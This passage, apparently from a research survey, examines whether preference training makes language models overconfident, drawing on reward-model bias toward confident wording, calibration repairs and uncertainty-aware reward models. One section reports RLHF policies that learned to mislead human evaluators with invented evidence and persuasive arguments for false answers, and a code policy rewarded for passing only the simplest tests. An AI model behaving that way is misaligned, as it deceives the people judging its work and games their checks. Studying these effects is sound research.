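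Huang and colleagues use the entropy of the first token as a measure of confidence. In the Zephyr series, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. But Zephyr's answers averaged 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong, and the first token of such an answer often just begins a sentence, so low entropy there is weak evidence of confidence in the fact.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) avoids much of the difficulty by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring calibration. It also compares a pretrained Mistral-7B with a supervised version and a DPO version from the Zephyr project. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Preference training seems to have caused most of the miscalibration in this family, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused a substantial part of it in Tülu 3.

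*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports an opposite case, in which text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI fine-tuned on highly rated samples, concentrated its probability on a few outputs more than RLHF models did. Many people had mistakenly attributed this to RLHF. Some RLHF models had higher entropy than their pretrained versions. Such results may conflict partly because researchers measure different kinds of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of token probabilities and on the variety of finished texts.

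### Longer preference training

Huang and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, and this experiment comes closest to tracking confidence while performance declines. They started with an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B that made 1,615 confident errors and trained it repeatedly on preference data. The figures below are for ordinary DPO.

| Passes through the data | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
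| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 1,745 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |

One pass added only 15 confident errors, but by the tenth pass accuracy had fallen by almost five points. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose from about 76% to 84% over the same period. A model that became suitably unsure of its worse answers would have become less confident as its accuracy fell.

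This is good evidence that preference training can cause overconfidence by itself, since the chat format and the supervised training stayed the same. But ten passes are many more than developers normally use. The researchers also did not measure a gold reward, so we can't tell from this run whether overconfidence begins at the same point as overoptimisation. Nor did the result hold for Qwen3-8B, where DPO did not keep widening the gap between the model's two most likely tokens.

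After ten passes of preference training, the network still contained information about which answers were wrong. A simple classifier trained on the model's middle-layer activations distinguished confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 in the pretrained model. Preference training had changed the probabilities the model gave to its answers much more than it had changed this internal information about whether they were correct.

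### Overconfidence without a learned reward model

Tülu 3's last training stage made overconfidence worse even though its rewards came from programs that check answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed the same effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, sampling eight answers to each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

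ECE can fall during such training merely because the model gets more answers right, so Ma and colleagues also measured the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities, but that would be close to zero for a long solution, so these figures probably use an average instead. They still show that confidence grew by more than accuracy justified.

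A model trained with a reward for correct answers gets the highest average reward by always giving its best guess. Suppose it has to judge whether answers are correct, and 70% of them are. If it always says "yes", its average reward is 0.7. If it says "yes" with a probability of 70% and "no" otherwise, its average reward is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 100%, whereas the loss in supervised fine-tuning on the same examples is lowest when that probability is 70%.

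Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the methods on identical data. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps each on seven tasks with known answers, such as news classification, school mathematics and trivia. The data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
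|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. But in the paper's figures, both lowered expected calibration error (ECE), and only DPO lowered AUROC. Assuming the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 94% at the start, 94% after GRPO and 93% after DPO, while accuracy improved. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so it may have had little room to become more confident. The experiment is better evidence that supervised training can repair overconfidence than that GRPO or DPO causes it.

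The finding by Xie and colleagues also seems to conflict with Tülu 3, where supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse. The training data probably explain the difference. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks, and supervised training makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. General instruction data often pair a question with a single definite answer, whether or not the pretrained model knows it. A model that imitates such data may learn to answer firmly either way, and nothing ensures that its confidence matches its accuracy on other questions.

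### How much of the effect comes from the reward model

These experiments only loosely limit how much of the overconfidence can be attributed to the reward model. In Tülu 3, the preference stage accounts for 38% to 46% of the added overconfidence, depending on the measure. That range covers all of DPO, including the preference labels, the loss and the number of training steps. None of it comes from a policy exploiting a separate reward model, as in the first two premises, because DPO doesn't use one. The percentages also depend on the order of the stages, because supervised training has already lowered the model's entropy, leaving less for DPO to remove.

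The early results from Anthropic and OpenAI involve learned reward models, but they compare a pretrained model with a finished policy, so they don't isolate the effect of the supervised stage. An experiment could separate the effect of the objective from that of reward model errors by using PPO to train one supervised policy against several reward models of different quality, with the same β and number of steps. If ECE rose equally in every run, the sharpening would come from the objective, whereas a larger rise with the worse reward models would mean that their errors caused the difference.

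A perfect reward model would probably not fully prevent overconfidence by itself. Verifiable rewards, which are based on checked answers, contain few errors, yet training on them still made models overconfident on new problems.

### Whether the gap widens on unfamiliar questions

The popular claim also requires confidence to exceed accuracy by more on questions unlike the training data. *The Alignment Paradox* allows an indirect test because it reports results on both TriviaQA and PopQA, which contains many more obscure subjects. The table shows its figures for Mistral-7B before and after tuning. The last row assumes that both versions were overconfident in every bin.

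| | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.5% → 38.2% | 45.1% → 59.6% |
| ECE | 0.045 → 0.312 | 0.036 → 0.243 |
| Average confidence | 33% → 69% | 49% → 84% |

Confidence rose by about 35 points on both sets, but accuracy improved less on PopQA, so overconfidence grew more there. ECE also increased more on PopQA for the other four models in the table, by 0.04 to 0.05. Within PopQA, confident errors were most frequent for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had 10 to 10,000 views a month.

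The wrong answers on obscure subjects seem to come from missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues measured the rank of the correct answer's first token when Mistral-7B made a confident error. The median rank was 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA. Training on TriviaQA questions had often concentrated probability on one of a few likely answers that included the right one, whereas on PopQA the right answer was often not among the likely answers and the model became highly confident in a guess.

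This supports a modest link between overconfidence and unfamiliar questions, but an obscure question is not necessarily far from the preference data. A question about a little-known film director may look just like the questions in that data. The difference could come from pretraining, where text about obscure subjects is rare. A proper test would vary the questions' distance from the preference data while keeping their difficulty for the pretrained model the same.

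Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature, 2.5, corrected overconfidence on all three of their sets of questions, which suggests that it wasn't much worse on some sets than on others. Their study also shows that a classifier can be underconfident or overconfident on unfamiliar questions, depending on what it was trained on. They trained classifiers on TriviaQA to predict whether a pretrained model would answer a question correctly. The larger classifiers were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, code and a word-prediction task, the classifiers were often poorly calibrated and mostly underconfident. After training on all four kinds of task, the classifier was overconfident on a fifth, school mathematics.

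Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect overconfidence on new questions. A network's probabilities change smoothly with its input, so a policy that is almost certain about one question will also be almost certain about very similar ones, even when their correct answers differ. For example, "Who was president of South Africa in 2019?" and "Who was president of South Africa in 2017?" differ by one digit, but the answers are Ramaphosa and Zuma. A policy trained to near certainty on the first question may give the same answer to the second with the same confidence. The argument explains how overconfidence can arise, but not how often it does, since a network can also learn to respond strongly to the year.

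*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence against the popular claim. It compares supervised and RLHF versions of two pretrained models on summarisation and instruction following, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. The RLHF versions performed better on new kinds of input, especially those very different from the training data, but gave less varied responses.

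Less variety fits the third premise, but better performance on unfamiliar inputs could limit overconfidence. Suppose a supervised model is always 80% confident and answers 75% of familiar questions and 55% of new ones correctly. An RLHF model is always 90% confident and answers 80% of familiar questions and 70% of new ones correctly. The RLHF model is more overconfident on familiar questions (by 10 points against 5) but less overconfident on new ones (by 20 points against 25). Kirk and colleagues measured quality and diversity, not calibration, so their results are compatible with this pattern but don't establish it.

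## Whether reward models prefer confident wording

RLHF could make a policy's answers sound overconfident without changing their content. If the reward model scores "It is Jacob Zuma" above "I think it is Jacob Zuma", PPO makes the firmer sentence more likely, however likely it is to be true. The fourth premise is that reward models score confident wording higher. Researchers can test this by varying how confident an answer sounds while keeping its content the same.

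### Identical answers with high and low confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran the best-known test. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The test had four modes:

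| Mode | First response | Second response | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen, no score | Rejected, no score | First |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score | First |
| Chosen with confidence | Chosen, high score | Same response, low score | First |
| Rejected with confidence | Rejected, high score | Same response, low score | Second |

The main results cover ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO policy whose probabilities imply a reward. Without confidence scores, both usually gave the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. They gave the rejected response the higher reward much more often when it had a high confidence score and the chosen response had a low one. When the two responses were identical except for their confidence scores, both models consistently gave the higher reward to the one with the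 high score, even if the response was a rejected one. Every other reward model that Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias, to varying degrees.

The researchers note that preference datasets rarely include prompts that ask for confidence or responses that state it. A line such as "Confidence: 9" is therefore out of distribution for most reward models, and the high scores they give it are extrapolated from other text. The bias was weaker without the added instruction. It is also unclear how wrong these scores are, because a rejected response may be accurate but less helpful than the chosen one.

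Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity in *One Bias After Another* by using questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. An accurate reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

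Better reward models, however, show a slightly stronger preference for confidence when they can recognise the right answer. Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to correct answers. They then correlated the label each reward model scored highest with whether it had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the best reward model, 0.18 for a mid-ranking one and zero for an old one from OpenAssistant.

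### When the preference reaches the policy

A reward model's bias can change a policy only through the responses the policy writes during training. Leng and colleagues' results illustrate this, although they draw a broader conclusion. They trained a supervised version of Llama3-8B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. One run used the prompts unchanged, and another used the same reward model but added the confidence instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. After training, each policy answered test questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

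The table covers answers that the policies gave directly, without written reasoning. Average confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.2075 | 93% | 41.1% | 0.4613 | 87% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.1729 | 94% | 46.5% | 0.4250 | 89% |
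| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.2222 | 100% | 44.1% | 0.5477 | 99% |

According to the paper, ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but here it lowered ECE on both sets of questions, and on four of the six sets overall. Confidence rose by one or two points and accuracy by about five. In a second series with Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO raised ECE on five of the six sets, by less than 0.02 each time.

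Adding confidence prompts had a much larger effect on Llama3-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 10.46%, its ECE was 0.8954 and its AUROC was 0.5. The accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 100%, which, together with the AUROC, suggests that the policy gave a confidence of 10 out of 10 for every answer, although nearly nine in ten were wrong.

A policy rarely states a confidence score unless a prompt asks for one, so ordinary PPO had almost no scores to reinforce. Once some prompts asked for a score, PPO could reinforce "Confidence: 10" more than "Confidence: 7". The same prompts affected Mistral-7B much less, raising its expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.03 on four datasets. Mistral-7B was trained with a KL penalty five times as large and a learning rate one-fifth as large, so its policy probably changed less during training.

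Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite this work for the claim that reward models' bias trains policies to be overconfident. The figures support that claim for training that includes requests for confidence scores, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF might still teach a policy to phrase its answers more firmly, but the experiment did not measure phrasing.

### Correcting the reward

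Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model before PPO begins. Each training example has four versions: the chosen and rejected responses, each with a high and a low confidence score. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on rejected ones. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 examples from each of twelve datasets and, where quality scores were available, kept pairs whose scores differed by a large margin. Without this filter, the "rejected" solution to a mathematics problem was often also correct but reached the answer by a different route.

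The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. The software removes the confidence statement from the response, scores what remains, and adjusts that score:

reward = r + w × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is a weight, set to 2. The running average m combines 10% of the latest batch's average score with 90% of the previous value of m. Higher stated confidence increases the reward for a response that scores above m and reduces it for one that scores below m.

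In the South African example, the Ramaphosa answer scored 1.4 and the Zuma answer −0.8. If m is 0.3, the Ramaphosa answer receives 2.28 with a confidence of 9 out of 10 and 0.74 with a confidence of 2. The Zuma answer receives −1.68 with a confidence of 9 and −0.14 with a confidence of 2.

For Llama3-8B, PPO-M lowered ECE to 0.121 on CommonsenseQA and 0.399 on TruthfulQA, and PPO-C lowered it to 0.046 and 0.349. The next table shows average results for direct answers across all six datasets, along with scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversations.

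| Training | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.426 | 51.5% | 0.55 | 7.34 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.411 | 54.1% | 0.55 | 8.00 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.459 | 53.8% | 0.51 | 7.81 |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 54.4% | 0.56 | 8.05 |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 53.6% | 0.54 | 7.87 |

The repairs kept accuracy and MT-Bench scores close to those of ordinary PPO. But AUROC also stayed near 0.55, little better than chance, so most of the improvement in ECE came from lowering confidence on right and wrong answers alike. By the same estimate as before, average confidence was 95% with ordinary PPO, 92% with PPO-M and 87% with PPO-C. Even 87% is very overconfident for a policy that is right about half the time.

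Raising the weight w from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration, lowering ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87. Combining PPO-M and PPO-C gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, no better than ordinary PPO. PPO-C removes the confidence statement before the reward model scores the response, so the reward model cannot apply the preference it learned from PPO-M.

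### Preference as a stand-in for correctness

Neither repair checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M treats the chosen response as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C treats any response that scores above average as deserving it. If the reward model has learned to favour blunt answers and scores Zuma above Ramaphosa, PPO-C rewards the policy for naming Zuma with high confidence. The error then affects both the answer and the stated confidence. Rewards based on known correct answers avoid this problem, but many RLHF prompts have no such answer.

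PPO-C also compares scores from different prompts with one running average, although the Bradley-Terry loss makes scores comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If the reward model happens to score answers about South African politics two points higher than answers about chemistry, the policy gets more reward for expressing confidence in its politics answers, whether or not they are correct.

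The other weakness is that the adjustment grows linearly with stated confidence, so moderate confidence never gets the largest reward. Suppose a policy's answers to one kind of question score 1 point above the average 60% of the time and 1 point below it the rest of the time. With w = 2, the average adjustment is 0.4 × (s − 0.5), which is highest when s is 1. The policy is therefore rewarded most for stating 10 out of 10, although 6 would be well calibrated. The runs probably ended long before the policy reached that extreme, but training for longer would make calibration worse.

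The DPO version, calibrated DPO, gave better results. It adds the two PPO-M terms to the ordinary DPO loss, with DPO's implied reward as r. It lowered the ECE of a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered ECE to 0.116 and 0.212, so part of the improvement came from the training data. Average AUROC over the six sets rose from 0.55 to 0.61, so this policy did get somewhat better at recognising its errors. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, rose from 13.4 to 15.9.

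Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without any training. They average its hidden states for hedged answers and for direct ones, and take the difference as a direction p that represents hedging. They then remove part of each response's hidden state h along that direction before the last layer computes a score:

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

At α = 1, the hidden state has no component along p, so the last layer can't use that direction. The corrected reward models still preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the answers correctly and hedged answers where they ranked them incorrectly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

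At α = 1, a similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" raised one reward model's correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered the best reward model's from 0.35 to 0.13. In the best reward model, the direction apparently contained real information about correctness as well as bias. Fein and colleagues did not train policies against the corrected reward models, so the effect on a policy's confidence is unknown.

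### Plain statements score highest

Attached scores are an unusual way to express confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested ordinary phrases instead. They gave an OpenAssistant reward model questions about the capitals of various countries, each paired with the opening of a possible reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

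The reward model therefore penalised hedging but did not reward emphasis. This changes the fourth premise without refuting it, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one, so a policy that drops its hedges sounds sure even if it never writes "certainly". In a game with trivia questions too hard for most people, 25 participants saw only the opening of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on both plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

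The size of the penalty may be misleading. The difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings, read as a Bradley-Terry gap, implies that 99.7% of people would prefer the plain one. But the openings contained no answer, and few labellers would have compared such fragments. The reward model is also the old one whose preference for confidence did not correlate with correctness in Fein and colleagues' test.

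### What human raters reward

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The order of preference is the same as the reward model's, but the differences are far smaller than one would expect from its score gaps.

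These counts do not show that raters dislike hedging itself. A model may hedge more when it knows less, and its hedged responses would then often be worse for other reasons. Some hedging, like InstructGPT's, also deserves a lower rating.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also found more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

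Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may seem more assertive. The error counts are better evidence because they compare crowdworkers with careful readers of the same kind of text. The study also found that Llama 2 13B, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. This only suggests that RLHF was the cause, since the models differed in many other ways.

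PPO can exploit such weaknesses in raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one policy to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. Correctness barely changed after PPO, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward model was trained on ordinary chatbot preferences, and from 41.0% to 65.1% when it was trained on judgements of this task.

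This is strong evidence that RLHF can make false answers more convincing, but it does not isolate the effect of confident wording. According to the evaluators' comments, the question-answering policy selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming policy was trained without a learned reward model. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

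Hedges can help readers even if they make an answer less appealing. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI system had placed puzzle pieces correctly. When messages were hedged, people gave lower ratings of correctness overall but were better at telling right placements from wrong ones. This benefit depended on putting hedges where the errors were, and there was no similar improvement when hedges were based on the system's own uncertainty. A rater who compares single answers sees that a hedge makes an answer less useful, but not how well hedges match errors over many answers.

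### Language models as judges

Many developers now use language models instead of people to compare responses, so a judge model's bias against hedging can enter the training data even when no person rates the responses. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judge models a question, a reference answer and a response to mark as correct or incorrect. Llama-3-8B marked 95.0% of GPT-4's correct responses as correct in their original wording, 90.1% with emphatic phrases added, and 47.8% with hedges added. Llama-3-70B's results varied much less, at 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%. Most judges favored plain statements most, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones, as the OpenAssistant reward model did.

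Human judges in the same study chose by correctness and paid little attention to phrasing. This seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' results, but the tasks differed. The benchmark's pairs had been filtered so that the right output was clearly distinguishable from the wrong one, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to find factual errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. People probably rely more on tone when the facts are hard to check, which is also when overconfidence does the most harm.

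Later work found the same bias in other settings. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored hedged answers from job interviews at 2.61 on average and confident ones at 3.28. The bias depends on how a developer sets up the judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate responses more assertive. This shifted the probability of the expected verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary judging procedure, but by at most 2 points under the most robust one.

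Training can reduce the bias too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats assertiveness as one of twelve biases and tests both judges that write verdicts and reward models that return scores. It counts a changed verdict as bias only if the judge was right before the wording changed, which separates bias from ignorance. To reduce the biases, it adds rejected responses that have the biased feature, such as "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9," to the training data. This reduced the biases overall and largely preserved the judges' accuracy. Unlike PPO-M, the method targets the phrases that policies use in ordinary answers, so it could work without asking for confidence scores.

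## Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Several methods have a reward model estimate the uncertainty of each score it gives. If a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.4 ± 0.2 and an unfamiliar briefing with twelve headings 1.9 ± 3, the larger uncertainty is a reason for the training software to discount the higher score. This helps only if the estimated uncertainty is large where the reward model is wrong, and the energy score of LeVine and colleagues does not meet that condition.

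### Ensembles

The most common method is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. The average serves as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The models should agree where the comparison data determine what a response should score, and extrapolate differently elsewhere. The standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, not disagreement between people. If a thousand people split evenly over two responses, every model learns a score difference near zero, so the models agree.

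Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. Adding a fourth model noticeably improved the results, but adding a fifth helped little. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computing as one, but still little compared with pretraining a larger language model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data by randomly counting each comparison either twice or not at all for each model.

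Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, yet the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be meaningless, because comparisons between answers determine only the gaps between their scores.

### Removing score offsets

Suppose three members of an ensemble score the two answers to the South African question like this:

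| Member | Ramaphosa | Zuma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 11.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| C | −8.6 | −10.8 | 2.2 |

The scores from all three ensemble members imply that 90% of people would prefer the Ramaphosa answer, yet the three scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 10. A developer who took the lowest score as a cautious estimate would always use member C's score. Subtracting a separate constant from each member's scores doesn't solve this, because the Bradley-Terry loss allows each member a different offset for every prompt.

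Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove the offsets by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

penalty = 0.01 × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. If it worked perfectly in the example, all three members would score the answers 1.1 and −1.1, and the false disagreement would disappear. Hong and colleagues' penalty squares the average of a whole batch, so a high offset on one prompt could cancel a low one on another. Squaring the sum for each pair prevents that.

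### Ensembles that share a language model

Most of an ensemble's computation goes into running the language model, so lighter versions share one model. One version freezes the language model and trains many small networks, called heads, on its hidden states. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, uses 20 heads of two layers each. The language model runs once per response, and the heads add little computation. An extra penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads stay different where the data allow it. But if the hidden state doesn't distinguish a true answer from a false one, no head can, and the heads may all give the same wrong score.

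An ensemble of LoRA adapters lets its members differ more from one another. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to the layers of a frozen model, so each member computes its own hidden states. *RewardUQ* uses eight adapters, which take up little memory, but the language model has to process each response once per adapter.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during scoring and scores each response repeatedly. The spread of the scores serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random patterns of dropout just before the last layer of a DPO policy and uses the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. The computation-heavy earlier layers need to run only once per response. The spread depends partly on what share of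 units the developer chooses to switch off.

### The Bayesian linear head

A different approach calculates uncertainty from the training comparisons themselves. Let z be the hidden state for a response, and let the score be a weighted sum of the numbers in z. Many sets of weights fit the comparisons about equally well. The Bayesian linear head approximates them with a normal distribution centred on the best set, which gives each score a standard deviation:

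uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The matrix H measures how much evidence the training comparisons provide about each direction in the space of hidden states. To compute it, the software takes the difference between the two hidden states in each comparison, forms the outer product of that difference with itself, and sums the results, adding a small constant for every direction. The inverse of H measures uncertainty, which is low in directions where the comparisons provide a lot of evidence.

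Suppose z contains two numbers, one for length and one for legal citations. The responses compared in training differed in length, with squared differences adding up to 99, but never in citations. Adding a constant of 1 to each total gives H the values 100 for length and 1 for citations. The uncertainty is √(1/100) = 0.1 for a response with z = (1, 0), 1 for z = (0, 1), and 5 for z = (0, 5). It therefore grows steadily as responses move in a direction that the comparisons did not cover. Computing it takes one small matrix calculation per response.

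The full method gives more weight to comparisons where the two scores are close. *RewardUQ* drops these weights to reduce computation, so H no longer depends on which response people chose. It measures whether the comparisons covered a direction, but not whether the reward model learned from them correctly. Length differs in almost every comparison, so a response that the reward model overrates for its length can still have low uncertainty.

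### Predicting the spread of labels

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each score. The variance is meant to capture label noise, including real differences of opinion, and makes the predicted preferences less certain. A score gap of 2.2 normally implies a 90% preference, but if each score has a variance of 4, the preference falls to about 75%. The extra output adds almost no computation. For an unfamiliar response, however, the model has to extrapolate the variance just as it does the mean.

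*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) combines several reward models that each predict a score and a variance. It measures uncertainty either by the largest difference between two models' scores, which reflects missing data, or by the largest variance that any model predicts, which is meant to cover both missing data and randomness in human preferences.

In quantile regression, the reward model predicts the range of likely ratings by outputting, for example, the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings should fall below. For the 90% value, an output one point below the actual rating adds 0.9 to the loss and an output one point above it adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the output. This also works for lopsided distributions, but training needs numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Like a predicted variance, the predicted range mainly reflects how much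 ratings vary among similar responses.

### Conformal intervals

A reward model's quantiles can be wrong, and conformal prediction uses held-out data to correct them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, set aside 20% of the training data for this. Their quantiles divide the rating scale into slices that should each contain the same share of ratings. For each held-out response, the software tries the narrowest slice, then the narrowest pair of adjacent slices, then the narrowest three, and so on, until its selection contains the actual rating. It then records how many slices it needed.

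With 99 held-out responses and a target of 90%, the software takes the 90th smallest of these numbers. For each new response, it uses the narrowest block of that many slices as the interval. If the new response comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The interval therefore contains the true rating at least 90% of the time, even if the reward model is poor, although a poor model's intervals will be wide.

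The guarantee applies only to average coverage. Suppose the intervals contain the true rating for 95% of familiar responses and 45% of unfamiliar ones, and nine in ten responses are familiar. Overall coverage is 90%, but it drops to 45% if the policy learns to write only unfamiliar responses. A second theorem gives about 90% coverage for nearly every individual response, but it assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones, which is in doubt here. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training could make the intervals unreliable.

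The tests used three datasets of rated responses, with an existing Llama 3 reward model as the starting point. Each method selected the half of the test responses to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty, and the table shows its mean squared error on that half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
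| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best other method on that dataset | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Conformal quantiles | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The predictions also explained more of the variation in the ratings than those of the best other method: 98.5% against 95.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 79.4% against 77.0% on UltraFeedback, and 54.3% against 52.7% on HelpSteer. Squared error fell by about two-thirds on PKU-SafeRLHF but only slightly on the other datasets. Each method also made its own predictions, so a lower error may come from better predictions as well as from a better choice of responses.

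The paper's abstract claims better calibration and less exploitation of the reward model. But the paper doesn't report how often the intervals contained the true rating, and its experiments include no policy training. The test responses also came from the same datasets as the training data, so the results are evidence only about responses similar to those in training.

### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four methods under the same conditions: ensembles of heads, LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and the Tülu 3 mixture (273,000), and tested them on RewardBench. They started either from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, which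 had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. They used the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require.

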